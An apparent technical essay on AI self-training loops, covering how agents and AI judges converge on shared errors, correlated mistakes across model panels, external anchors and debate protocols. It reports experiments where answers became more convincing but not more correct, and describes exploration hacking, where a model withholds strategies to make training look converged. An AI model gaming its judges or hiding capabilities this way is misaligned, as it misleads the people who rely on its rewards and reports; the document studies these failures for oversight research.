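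Even frequent exploration may fail if the judge can't represent the truth. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk–Nash equilibrium to an agent that can either flatter users or answer honestly. In the paper, the restricted beliefs belong to the agent, but the calculation is the same for a judge. The judge has one parameter, θ. It predicts that people approve of flattery with probability θ and of honest answers with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent people who mostly approve of both.

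Suppose people in fact approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 90% of the honest ones. If the agent gives honest answers a share q of the time, the best-fitting θ is

θ = 0.6(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.6 − 0.5q

If the agent always flatters, the judge learns θ = 0.6 and predicts only 40% approval for honesty, so the agent keeps flattering. If 10% of the answers are honest, θ is 0.55, and the judge still predicts more approval for flattery, even though people approved of 90% of the honest answers in its data. θ falls below one half, and the agent switches to honesty, only when more than 20% of the answers are honest. A judge with a separate score for each kind of answer would need only a handful of honest answers to learn that people prefer them.

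## Can agent and judge agree on the same mistake, and do more judges help?

Honest human ratings tend to reveal when the judge has overrated a response. Without them, the agent and the judge learn only from each other and can converge on the same mistake.

A small game shows why. The agent and the judge each pick one of two answers to a question. Both earn 1 point if they pick the same answer and 0 if they don't:

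| | Judge picks the right answer | Judge picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the right answer | 1 each | 0 each |
| Agent picks the wrong answer | 0 each | 1 each |

The agent and judge are in equilibrium whether both pick the right answer or both pick the wrong one, because in either case neither can gain by switching alone. The payoff is also the same. Suppose the law gives landlords 21 days to return a deposit, but the agent and the judge both go by 14. Whichever corrected itself first would lose the point it gets for agreeing. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the game gives no extra reward for being right.

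A stable outcome in which both sides are wrong is a shared-error equilibrium. Most judges don't earn points, but the game still describes loops in which training moves each side towards the other. This happens when two models reward each other, and most directly when one network is both agent and judge.

### What economists learned about paying for agreement

Economists and computer scientists faced this problem with human raters. They wanted honest answers to questions that nobody can check, such as how good a restaurant is, so they could base pay only on how the raters' reports compared. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) analyses schemes that reward matching reports. One is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same image and score when both type the same word.

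They prove that every scheme with a finite number of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium, in which the reports reveal nothing about what the players know. If all players ignore what they have seen, no report depends on the facts, so knowing the facts doesn't help anyone earn more. The players are then in an ordinary game with finitely many moves, and every such game has an equilibrium. The argument works for any payment rule, including much more sophisticated ones than paying for a match.

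Players who start out honest can end up in such an equilibrium. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, a hidden value is either X or Y, and two players earn 1 point if they report the same value:

| Situation | Probability | True value | What player 1 knows | What player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | X | it is 1 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | Y | it is 2 or 3 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 25% | Y | it is 2 or 3 | it is 3 |

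Player 1 always knows the value. Player 2 can't tell situation 1 from situation 2 and honestly reports X in both, because X is more likely. If both are honest, they agree 65% of the time. But player 1 can work out that when the value is Y, player 2 will probably say X. By always saying X, player 1 raises agreement to 75%. Player 2 then does best by always saying X too, and they agree every time. The accuracy of player 1's reports has fallen from 100% to 40%.

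Waggoner and Chen present this as the reasoning of rational players, not as a model of training, but a loop that trained each side in turn to match the other would take the same steps. They also prove that no scheme can give every player a strict reason to be truthful unless the payments depend on what the players know. An agent with expert knowledge that its judge lacks is in player 1's position, because the judge can't reward a distinction it can't make.

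Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed a payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and a buyer has a good experience with probability 85% if it is good and 45% if it is poor. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If she were paid only for matching the next buyer's report, she would hide her bad experience. Their rule, called peer prediction, uses her report to forecast the next buyer's report, then pays her the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the report the next buyer actually makes. On average, she then earns −0.69 for reporting the bad experience and −0.75 for hiding it.

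This comparison assumes the next buyer is honest. If the next buyer will report a good experience regardless, she earns more by doing the same. In this example, buyers who all report good experiences earn −0.34 each, while honest buyers average −0.63, so the dishonest equilibrium pays better. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, report that truth-telling typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium of peer prediction, and modify the method so that in general it is. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) similarly sets payments that leave the uninformative equilibria in place but make them pay nothing.

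Giving the honest equilibrium a higher reward doesn't guarantee that players will reach it. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that people in laboratory experiments don't always tell the truth under peer prediction, and suggests that the other equilibria may be part of the reason. Training is even less likely to jump from one equilibrium to another, because it makes small changes and keeps those that immediately raise the reward. Waggoner and Chen mention two common remedies, which are to make the good equilibrium the obvious one for players to settle on and to check a small share of the answers against the facts. Adding players who are known to be honest combines the two. Like checking answers, it brings in information from outside the game.

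### More convincing answers that are no more correct

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far an agent and its judge can drift from the truth together. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It then trained with direct preference optimization, the procedure Yuan and colleagues used, on pairs of one answer it had accepted and one it had rejected.

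Zhou tracked the results with a program that checked the model's final answers to 1,319 other questions against the answer key. Neither the judge nor the training ever used this key. The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted as correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were actually correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance levelled off at around 90% and accuracy hardly changed. To someone without the answer key, the loop would have seemed to improve quickly and then converge.

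The judge is the same network as the agent, so it could have become more lenient during training. To test this, Zhou had the original judge grade the agent's wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later answers were tidy and on average shorter, but their arithmetic was wrong.

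A control experiment kept the training method and data the same but based the reward on the answer key instead of the judge. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. In the same comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat. This is good evidence that the judge's reward, not the training method, caused the inflation.

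How large the gap can get depends on the agent's accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) of the answers correctly and (1 − a)f of them mistakenly, so

gap = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f − a = (1 − a)f − a·m

Since f is at most 1 and m is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − a. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but in this form it can't fail, because it only says that a judge can't accept more than all of the answers. It becomes a real prediction when a is the accuracy before training, since training could lower the accuracy and open up a wider gap. The more interesting finding is how close the gap came to the bound:

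| Agent and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

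The main result comes from an artificial setting, in which Zhou kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning and asking for a short structured answer. When the model could reason, the gap was small, and on TruthfulQA the judge was slightly too strict. The gap was small mainly because the agent gave few wrong answers. In the single run with reasoning, the judge still ended up accepting 54% of them. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the agent usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where developers most want it to improve.

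Chance also affects whether acceptance inflates. Zhou ran the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both agent and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation.

The same thing can happen without training. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and picked the one it judged best. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 points but raised the share of programs that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

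### Why a panel of judges can share the mistake

An obvious precaution is to ask a different model. Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B agent's answers to judges that had played no part in its training, and also formed a panel from three model families that accepted an answer only if all its members did. These are the shares of wrong answers that each accepted in one of the runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
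|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the agent itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the agent had trained only against itself. The panel did hardly better than Llama, its strictest member. This run was also the mildest of the three, and on average the panel ended up accepting 65% of the wrong answers.

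Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to the same signal, s, which stands for how plausible an answer looks. Judge i accepts a wrong answer with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises, and for a given s the judges decide independently. Take any voting rule that is monotone, meaning that changing one judge's vote from "reject" to "accept" can never turn an accepted answer into a rejected one. Majority votes, unanimous votes and votes with positive weights are all monotone. The argument then has three steps:

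1. As s rises, each judge becomes more likely to accept, or at least no less likely.
2. Extra votes to accept can't hurt an answer under a monotone rule, so the panel's acceptance probability can't fall either.
3. Any sensible panel accepts when all its members do, so its acceptance probability is at least q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s). Where every judge is almost certain to accept, so is the panel.

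Suppose three judges each accept a clumsy wrong answer with probability 0.4 and a polished one with probability 0.95. If the vote must be unanimous, the panel accepts 6% of the clumsy answers and 86% of the polished ones. An agent that learns to polish its mistakes usually gets past the panel, and no other monotone voting rule would stop it. If half of the wrong answers are polished, the panel accepts 46% of all wrong answers. Someone who knew only that each judge accepts 67.5% of them on average, and assumed the judges' errors were independent, would have predicted 31%.

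The argument doesn't cover a judge that responds to something other than plausibility, such as one that runs the program it is judging. It also doesn't apply if one judge remains fairly unlikely to accept even the most plausible mistakes, because a unanimous panel is at least as strict as that judge. Llama's effect on the panel illustrates this.

Training against the whole panel can teach the agent to make mistakes that many different judges accept. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

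### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Whether a second judge helps depends on how often each judge is wrong and how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this as a formula. If two judges accept shares f₁ and f₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

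f₁f₂ + ρ·√(f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that share to 9.8% and 8.2% respectively.

In their measurements, switching to a judge from another family helped even less than this. They tested 15 open models by reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another way of reading the verdicts, it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. Lower correlation helps little if the new judge makes more mistakes. In the example, cutting both judges' error rates from 20% to 15% would lower the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 6.8% at the same correlation.

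*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. But shared errors distort judging in any case, because a judge that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

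The overlap seems even larger when a question has a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translates such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

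k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they classified how one sentence relates to another, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges like these could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and people disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings.

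Even these correlations can understate how often a whole group fails, because they only compare two models at a time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice what their pairwise correlations predicted. A vote can only return an answer that one of the models gave, so no vote among these models could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. All the models failed on just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

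These figures describe fixed questions and models that weren't being trained against a judge. Training can increase the overlap, as it did when it raised the share of wrong answers that Zhou's panel accepted from 41% to 73%. A low correlation before training is therefore weak evidence that a panel will keep rejecting wrong answers during training.

### A judge that answers first

Zhou greatly reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by making it write down its own answer first and counting the verdict as "accept" only if the two answers matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer when uncertain. The judge could see the agent's answer in both cases. The test had 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. The same change lowered a Llama judge's false acceptance rate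 to 3.5%.

If the judge reaches its answer independently of the agent, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate is then at most its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7% here. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem accepted ten times as many wrong answers, so the agent's answer must have influenced its verdicts.

Zhou also had such a judge provide the reward, this time hiding the agent's answer until the judge had solved the problem. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the agent's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

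Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming problems, this reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The judge in the mathematics experiment had an unusual advantage, because the same network was right 97% of the time when it answered as a judge and about 30% of the time as an agent with its reasoning suppressed. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved problems could also write up to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments), while the ordinary judge could write only 256, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

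The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which short stories and advice don't have. It protects against shared mistakes only to the extent that the judge's errors are independent of the agent's. On questions like those about Colombian law, a judge that answered first would often choose the same tempting wrong option as the agent and then accept the agent's answer.

### Two models that train each other

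Co-RL, a training method from Yang and colleagues, rewards two separate models for agreeing. Both answer the same questions, and each earns a reward when its answer matches the other's majority answer. When a model learns from its own votes, the answer it initially favors tends to displace the others. In Co-RL, the other model's votes determine which answer is rewarded.

Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B answer correctly. Let V(p) be the probability that a vote among a model's samples comes out right. With three samples, V(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p), and the average change in A is

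dp_A/dt = √2·η·p_A²(1 − p_A)²·(2V(p_B) − 1)

The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped. Everything before the last bracket is positive, so A improves if B is right more than half the time and gets worse otherwise. The models therefore improve each other if both are mostly right and make each other worse if both are mostly wrong.

If one model is mostly right and the other mostly wrong, they move towards each other, and the outcome depends on which crosses one half first. Yang and colleagues prove that both models end up right if p_A + p_B starts above 1, and wrong if it starts below 1. At exactly 1, the two changes cancel and both models drift to one half, but any small disturbance then makes them either both right or both wrong.

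| Starting p for A and B | Average accuracy before | After training on their own votes | After training on each other's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 45% | 50% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues use the case of 0.9 and 0.2 to show that a strong model can raise a weak one's accuracy. The last row is the mirror image, in which the weak model lowers the accuracy of a strong one that would have reached 100% by itself. Yang and colleagues prove that Co-RL enlarges the set of starting points from which both models end up right. By symmetry, it equally enlarges the set from which both end up wrong. If every pair of starting values were equally common, Co-RL and separate voting would both average 50%. Co-RL does better only if the two models' average accuracy is above one half on most of the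 questions where they differ.

The experiments suggest that this is often true. Before any training, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems. Exactly one of the two models was right on 29% to 33% of the problems when they came from different families, and on 19% to 25% when the pair was two models from the same family or two samples from one model. With different families, one model therefore has more chances to correct the other. This is compatible with the small benefit Gorbett and colleagues found, because they counted the mistakes both models make, and a second family may hardly reduce those.

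Yang and colleagues then trained two Qwen and two Llama models in mixed pairs, giving one model in each pair reworded versions of the questions to make the two differ more. Averaged over the four models and seven benchmarks, accuracy was:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.0% |
| On the model's own votes | 47.9% |
| On the answer key | 48.9% |
| On the other model's votes, with reworded questions | 49.8% |

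Another model's votes can't be more accurate than the answer key, so part of the lead in the last row must come from something else, such as the reworded questions or chance. The comparison with a model's own votes is more informative. Across twelve runs, the gain over voting alone was larger when the two models still disagreed more at the end of training. The larger Qwen and Llama models also avoided the late collapse that voting alone produced, and finished about 22 points ahead on one mathematics test. In *Dual Consensus*, Du and colleagues (2026) look for a similar benefit with only one model. They temporarily train a copy of it away from the answers it gives most often, then use the copy as a second voter.

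In theory, the disagreement that makes Co-RL work should eventually disappear, because both of its stable outcomes are complete agreement. At the end of training, models from different families agreed on about 68% of the problems, and on 60% with reworded questions. These runs therefore stopped well before the models ran out of corrections for each other, so they don't show how many shared mistakes would remain once the models agreed on everything.

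## What must an outside signal do before convergence means anything?

Two models that check only each other can settle on any mistake they share. Developers can rule this out only with an external anchor, a signal about human utility or truth that the loop doesn't produce and can't change. Examples include an answer key and the result of running a program. But an outside signal isn't always enough, since a judge that learned from exact human ratings still led its agent past the best response. We can work out what the signal must do by starting from what an accurate judge would guarantee.

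### What an accurate judge guarantees

Call a response reachable if the agent could come to write it during training, even if it hardly ever does now. Suppose that once the loop has settled, the judge's score J(y) is within ε of the human utility U(y) for every reachable response y. Let ŷ be the response the judge scores highest, and y* the one that is best for people. Then:

1. U(ŷ) ≥ J(ŷ) − ε, because the judge overrates ŷ by at most ε.
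2. J(ŷ) ≥ J(y*), because ŷ is the judge's favourite.
3. J(y*) ≥ U(y*) − ε, because the judge underrates y* by at most ε.

Together these give

U(ŷ) ≥ U(y*) − 2ε

If the judge's scores are within 0.05 of what responses are worth to people, the highest-scoring response is worth at most 0.1 less than the best one. The loss can be that large because two responses worth 0.8 and 0.7 could both score 0.75, and the agent might choose the worse one. More generally, if the scores are accurate to within ε and the agent's response scores η below the highest-scoring one, the loss is at most 2ε + η.

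A proof of convergence is useful when the judge is accurate, meaning ε is small. If the proof shows that the agent ends up at or near what the judge rates highest, then η is also small, and the agent's result is close to the best possible under U. If ε is large, we can't conclude anything about U from the same proof.

A loss can occur only if the judge overrates its favourite response, ŷ, or underrates the best one, y*. Adding 0.3 to every score does no harm because the ranking stays the same. But nobody knows in advance which responses will be ŷ and y*, so the judge has to be accurate on every reachable response.

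### Why accuracy on current responses is not enough

Developers usually test a judge on the responses the agent writes now. The average error can be tiny even when the error on a rare response is huge. If the agent writes a certain response once in 100,000 times, even an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds only 0.00001 to the average. If that response is harmful and the judge gives it the top score, training will make it common.

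How much a test on current responses guarantees depends on how far the agent moves. Suppose a later agent π′ gives no response more than C times the probability that the current agent π gives it. Then

Σ π′(y)·|J(y) − U(y)| ≤ C · Σ π(y)·|J(y) − U(y)|

so the average error can grow by at most a factor of C. An average error of 0.01 today guarantees at most 0.04 if C is 4. If C is 100, it guarantees nothing.

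C can grow quickly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The paper's example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images per request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. In the paper's analysis, one round multiplies the probability of any response by less than K. With four candidates, C could therefore approach 4 after one round, 16 after two and about a million after ten.

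Testing and retraining the judge every round helps, but the correction comes late. Gauthier and colleagues describe how, by the time the judge has stopped overrating one kind of response, the agent may have moved on to another that the judge hasn't been trained on yet.

### Six conditions

The judge can stay close to U only if accurate information about U keeps reaching it. This gives six conditions, each of which rules out a particular failure:

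1. The signal depends on U. Otherwise the loop settles in the same place whatever people want, as loops based on log-probabilities or votes do.
2. The loop can't move the signal. If raters come to like whatever the agent writes, their ratings will agree with the judge without confirming anything.
3. The signal's weight doesn't fade over the rounds. If it does, the loop can end up where it would have gone with no signal at all, only later.
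4. The signal covers the responses the agent could reach. Otherwise a good response that the judge underrates may never get a rating.
5. The judge can represent what the signal teaches. Otherwise it may fit the agent's current responses by getting others wrong.
6. The signal's errors are independent of the agent's. Otherwise the signal approves the very mistakes that the agent tends to make.

Another experiment by Gauthier and colleagues shows what can happen when the judge is too simple. A response had 50 features, of which people cared about three, and the judge could only give each feature a weight and add up the results. In every round it learned from the exact utility of the agent's latest response. The agent still relied more and more on the other 47 features, and its utility fell. (This judge also kept no earlier ratings, which may have contributed.)

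For the condition on errors, the kind of mistake a signal makes matters more than the number. A checker that gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time still favours correct answers, but one that always accepts the same kind of polished mistake lets the agent earn full marks by making that mistake every time. One attempt to get independent errors is to have the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the agent's.

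A loop that violates some of these conditions can still end well, for instance because the starting model was good, but a proof of convergence doesn't show that it will.

### A toy judge with an anchor

A made-up model shows how much the anchor's weight matters. Let b be the judge's bias, from 0 (accurate) to 1 (completely wrong). Without an anchor, each round closes 5% of the remaining distance to 1, so b becomes 0.95b + 0.05. Now let an unbiased anchor make up a share α of what the judge learns from:

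b → (1 − α)(0.95b + 0.05)

This is a contraction for every α, because each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.95(1 − α). The fixed point is

b = 0.05(1 − α) / (0.05 + 0.95α)

| Anchor's weight, α | Bias the loop converges to | Distance remaining after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 48% |

The statement "this loop converges" is equally true of the judge that ends up completely wrong and the one that ends up nearly accurate.

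An anchor of 10% removes more than two thirds of the bias here because each round of the loop moves the bias only 5% of the way to 1. If each round moved it 50% of the way, the same anchor would leave a bias of 0.82. So no single share of human data is enough for every loop.

The model also shows what happens when the anchor fades. Suppose developers collect one batch of human labels at the start. Each round they add an equally large batch of new responses, and the latest judge relabels everything except the human batch. The anchor's weight in round k is then 1/k, and the bias after k rounds works out as

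b = 1 − 20(1 − 0.95ᵏ)/k

The bias is 0.20 after 10 rounds, 0.80 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000. It approaches 1, just as it would without any human labels.

If the developers kept the older machine labels instead of redoing them, the bias would still creep towards 1, reaching only 0.28 after 1,000 rounds. This agrees with the general advice to keep old data. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that a model's error stays bounded over any number of rounds if new data add to the real data instead of replacing them. Unlike the toy loop, that setting has no judge pushing every batch in the same direction.

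An anchor that the loop can influence is much weaker than its share of the judge's training data suggests. Suppose human labels make up half of what the judge learns from, but raters pick up 90% of the judge's bias. The loop then converges to a bias of 0.33 instead of 0.05. If raters pick up all of the judge's bias, the loop converges to a bias of 1 for any α below 1, just as it would if the anchor had that full bias from the start.

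### Training on what people pick

Ferbach and colleagues study a loop in which users pick a candidate response with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the reward they attach to it. They prove that if the next model trains only on the picks, the loop converges to a model that produces only the highest-reward responses among those the starting model could produce. If r is human utility, these are the responses that are best for people, which is close to what one would want from a convergence theorem.

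With many candidates per choice, each round multiplies a response's probability by eʳ, where r is its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A response that starts at 1% and has a reward one point above all the others passes 99% in the tenth round.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that users choose by the same r in every round and that r is what they want. The proof holds for any fixed r, good or bad. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues made the choice among images depend on a classifier's confidence in each one. The average reward rose as predicted, but the proportions of the ten image classes, which started out about equal, became increasingly uneven. Nobody had asked for this imbalance, which arose because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

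The theorem also assumes that the starting model gives the best responses nonzero probability and that training uses the exact probabilities. Real training uses only samples, so users, like raters, may never see a response that the model hardly ever produces.

### Mixing in a fixed share of real data

Many researchers study such loops because they worry about models that train on their own output. The usual remedy is to add real data in every round. For loops without any picking, Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model that starts close enough converges to the model that best fits the real data. Earlier work required generated data to make up less than a third of the mix, but this theorem allows any share, provided the best model in the family fits the real data closely enough. Sengupta cites another theorem, by Shi Fu and colleagues (2025), in which a constant share α of real data keeps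 the accumulated error to at most 1/α times the error a single round adds.

The fixed point here is a faithful copy of the real data, so it is good only if the data are good. A model that perfectly copied online discussions about tenancy law would also copy their mistakes.

Adding picks moves the fixed point away from the data. Ferbach and colleagues show that if the loop starts at the reference data, the average of eʳ stays above its starting level, and that the drift from the reference data stays bounded as long as picks make up less than 1/K of the mix. A short calculation turns this into a limit on C. Let s be the share of picks, and suppose no response currently has more than M times its probability in the reference data. After the next round, no response has more than (1 − s) + sKM times that probability. This is no larger than M if

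M = (1 − s) / (1 − sK)

With four candidates and 20% picks, M is 4, so C never exceeds 4, however many rounds the loop runs. With picks alone, C could reach a million in ten rounds. If the scores behind the picks have an average error of 0.01 on the reference data, their average error on this loop's outputs is at most 0.04 in any round.

The reference data limit how far the agent can follow a good score as well as how far it can exploit a bad one. If the best response makes up one in 100,000 responses in the reference data, this loop will never produce it more than four times in 100,000.

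Real data also may not outweigh a corrupted signal. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) runs a similar loop in which some of the picks are malicious. It reports that adding real data moved the generated images towards the real distribution, but that a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) replace fixed user preferences with preferences that move a step each round towards whatever the model now produces. If users' picks are the only signal, every response has a fixed point at which the model produces only that response and users like it best. In a simulation with ten classes of image, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and cats took over when users initially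 preferred cats.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, each round is a contraction on the model and the preferences together, so the loop has a single fixed point. That point depends on the reference data and their weight, not on what users wanted at the start. When 90% of the training data came from an even mix of classes, the loop ended with a roughly even mix whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. If U is what users originally wanted, the loop is therefore certain to lose it. The proof would also hold for badly chosen reference data.

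The theorem also demands far more reference data than the experiments used. The share of generated data must be below 1/(L_p + 2L_w), where

L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

and τ measures how sharply users discriminate between candidates. At τ = 1, the limit is about 0.3%. At τ = 5, the value in the experiments, it is about one part in ten billion. The simulated loop looked stable with 10% generated data, so the true limit is probably much higher, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worst-case.

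### Debate with a truthful final judge

Reference data help only if someone already has good examples. For questions too hard for people to answer or check directly, some researchers propose debate, in which two AI models argue about an answer and a person judges a small part of the argument. One model splits its argument into subclaims, the other challenges one, and they repeat this until they disagree about something a person can easily check.

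*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a known weakness of this idea. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find the range with the factor, so the honest one can't point to the false subclaim.

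In their version, a prover answers the question and an estimator checks the argument:

1. The prover splits the argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim, and the prover gains if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named.

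With q ranges, the estimator can assign each a 1/q chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so it can't show that the estimator is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the prover's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium of this game. They can prove something about correctness, as well as about where training can converge, because they assume that the human judgement in the last round is always right. They define a correct answer as one that a full proof would support if human judgement checked every step. If we replace this ideal judge with a biased one, the proof still works, but the debaters settle on answers that are correct by the biased judge's standard.

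The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim in an honest argument, and the argument must be stable. In a stable argument, if each subclaim's answer has at most probability x of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρx of being wrong. If two thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most do. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. The possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the human verdict at the end counts the most.

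This requires extreme precision. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 in the paper's notation for the depth of the argument, and ε = 1%, more than 95% of answers would be correct. But the players' payoffs must then be within ε/ρ^(d+1), or about 0.0000024, of the best they could get, when the final round alone can be worth up to 1. The conditions on the argument may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of that tolerance, which contributes a factor of about 170 billion. The theorem shows that the incentives point the right way, but it is far from describing a practical training run.

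The prover's reward therefore becomes evidence of whether its answers are right. An honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Against a well-trained estimator, a prover that is right with probability p earns at most p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small margin, so one that earns close to 1/ρ^(d+1) must usually be right. In the loops based on votes or log-probabilities, the reward rose in the same way whether the answers were right or wrong.

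Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would still have to show before relying on such a theorem. Their example is an AI research agent working inside a company. The developers would need to show four things:

- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game.
- At such an equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong.
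- Its error rate stays low in use, which Buhl and colleagues would ensure by continuing to train it.
- The errors that remain can't add up to a disaster.

A flat training curve doesn't establish the first of these. A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Training would then appear to have converged even though the agent could still earn much more reward, and η in the 2ε guarantee would be large without anyone noticing. Buhl and colleagues suggested ways to detect this but had no reliable method, and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

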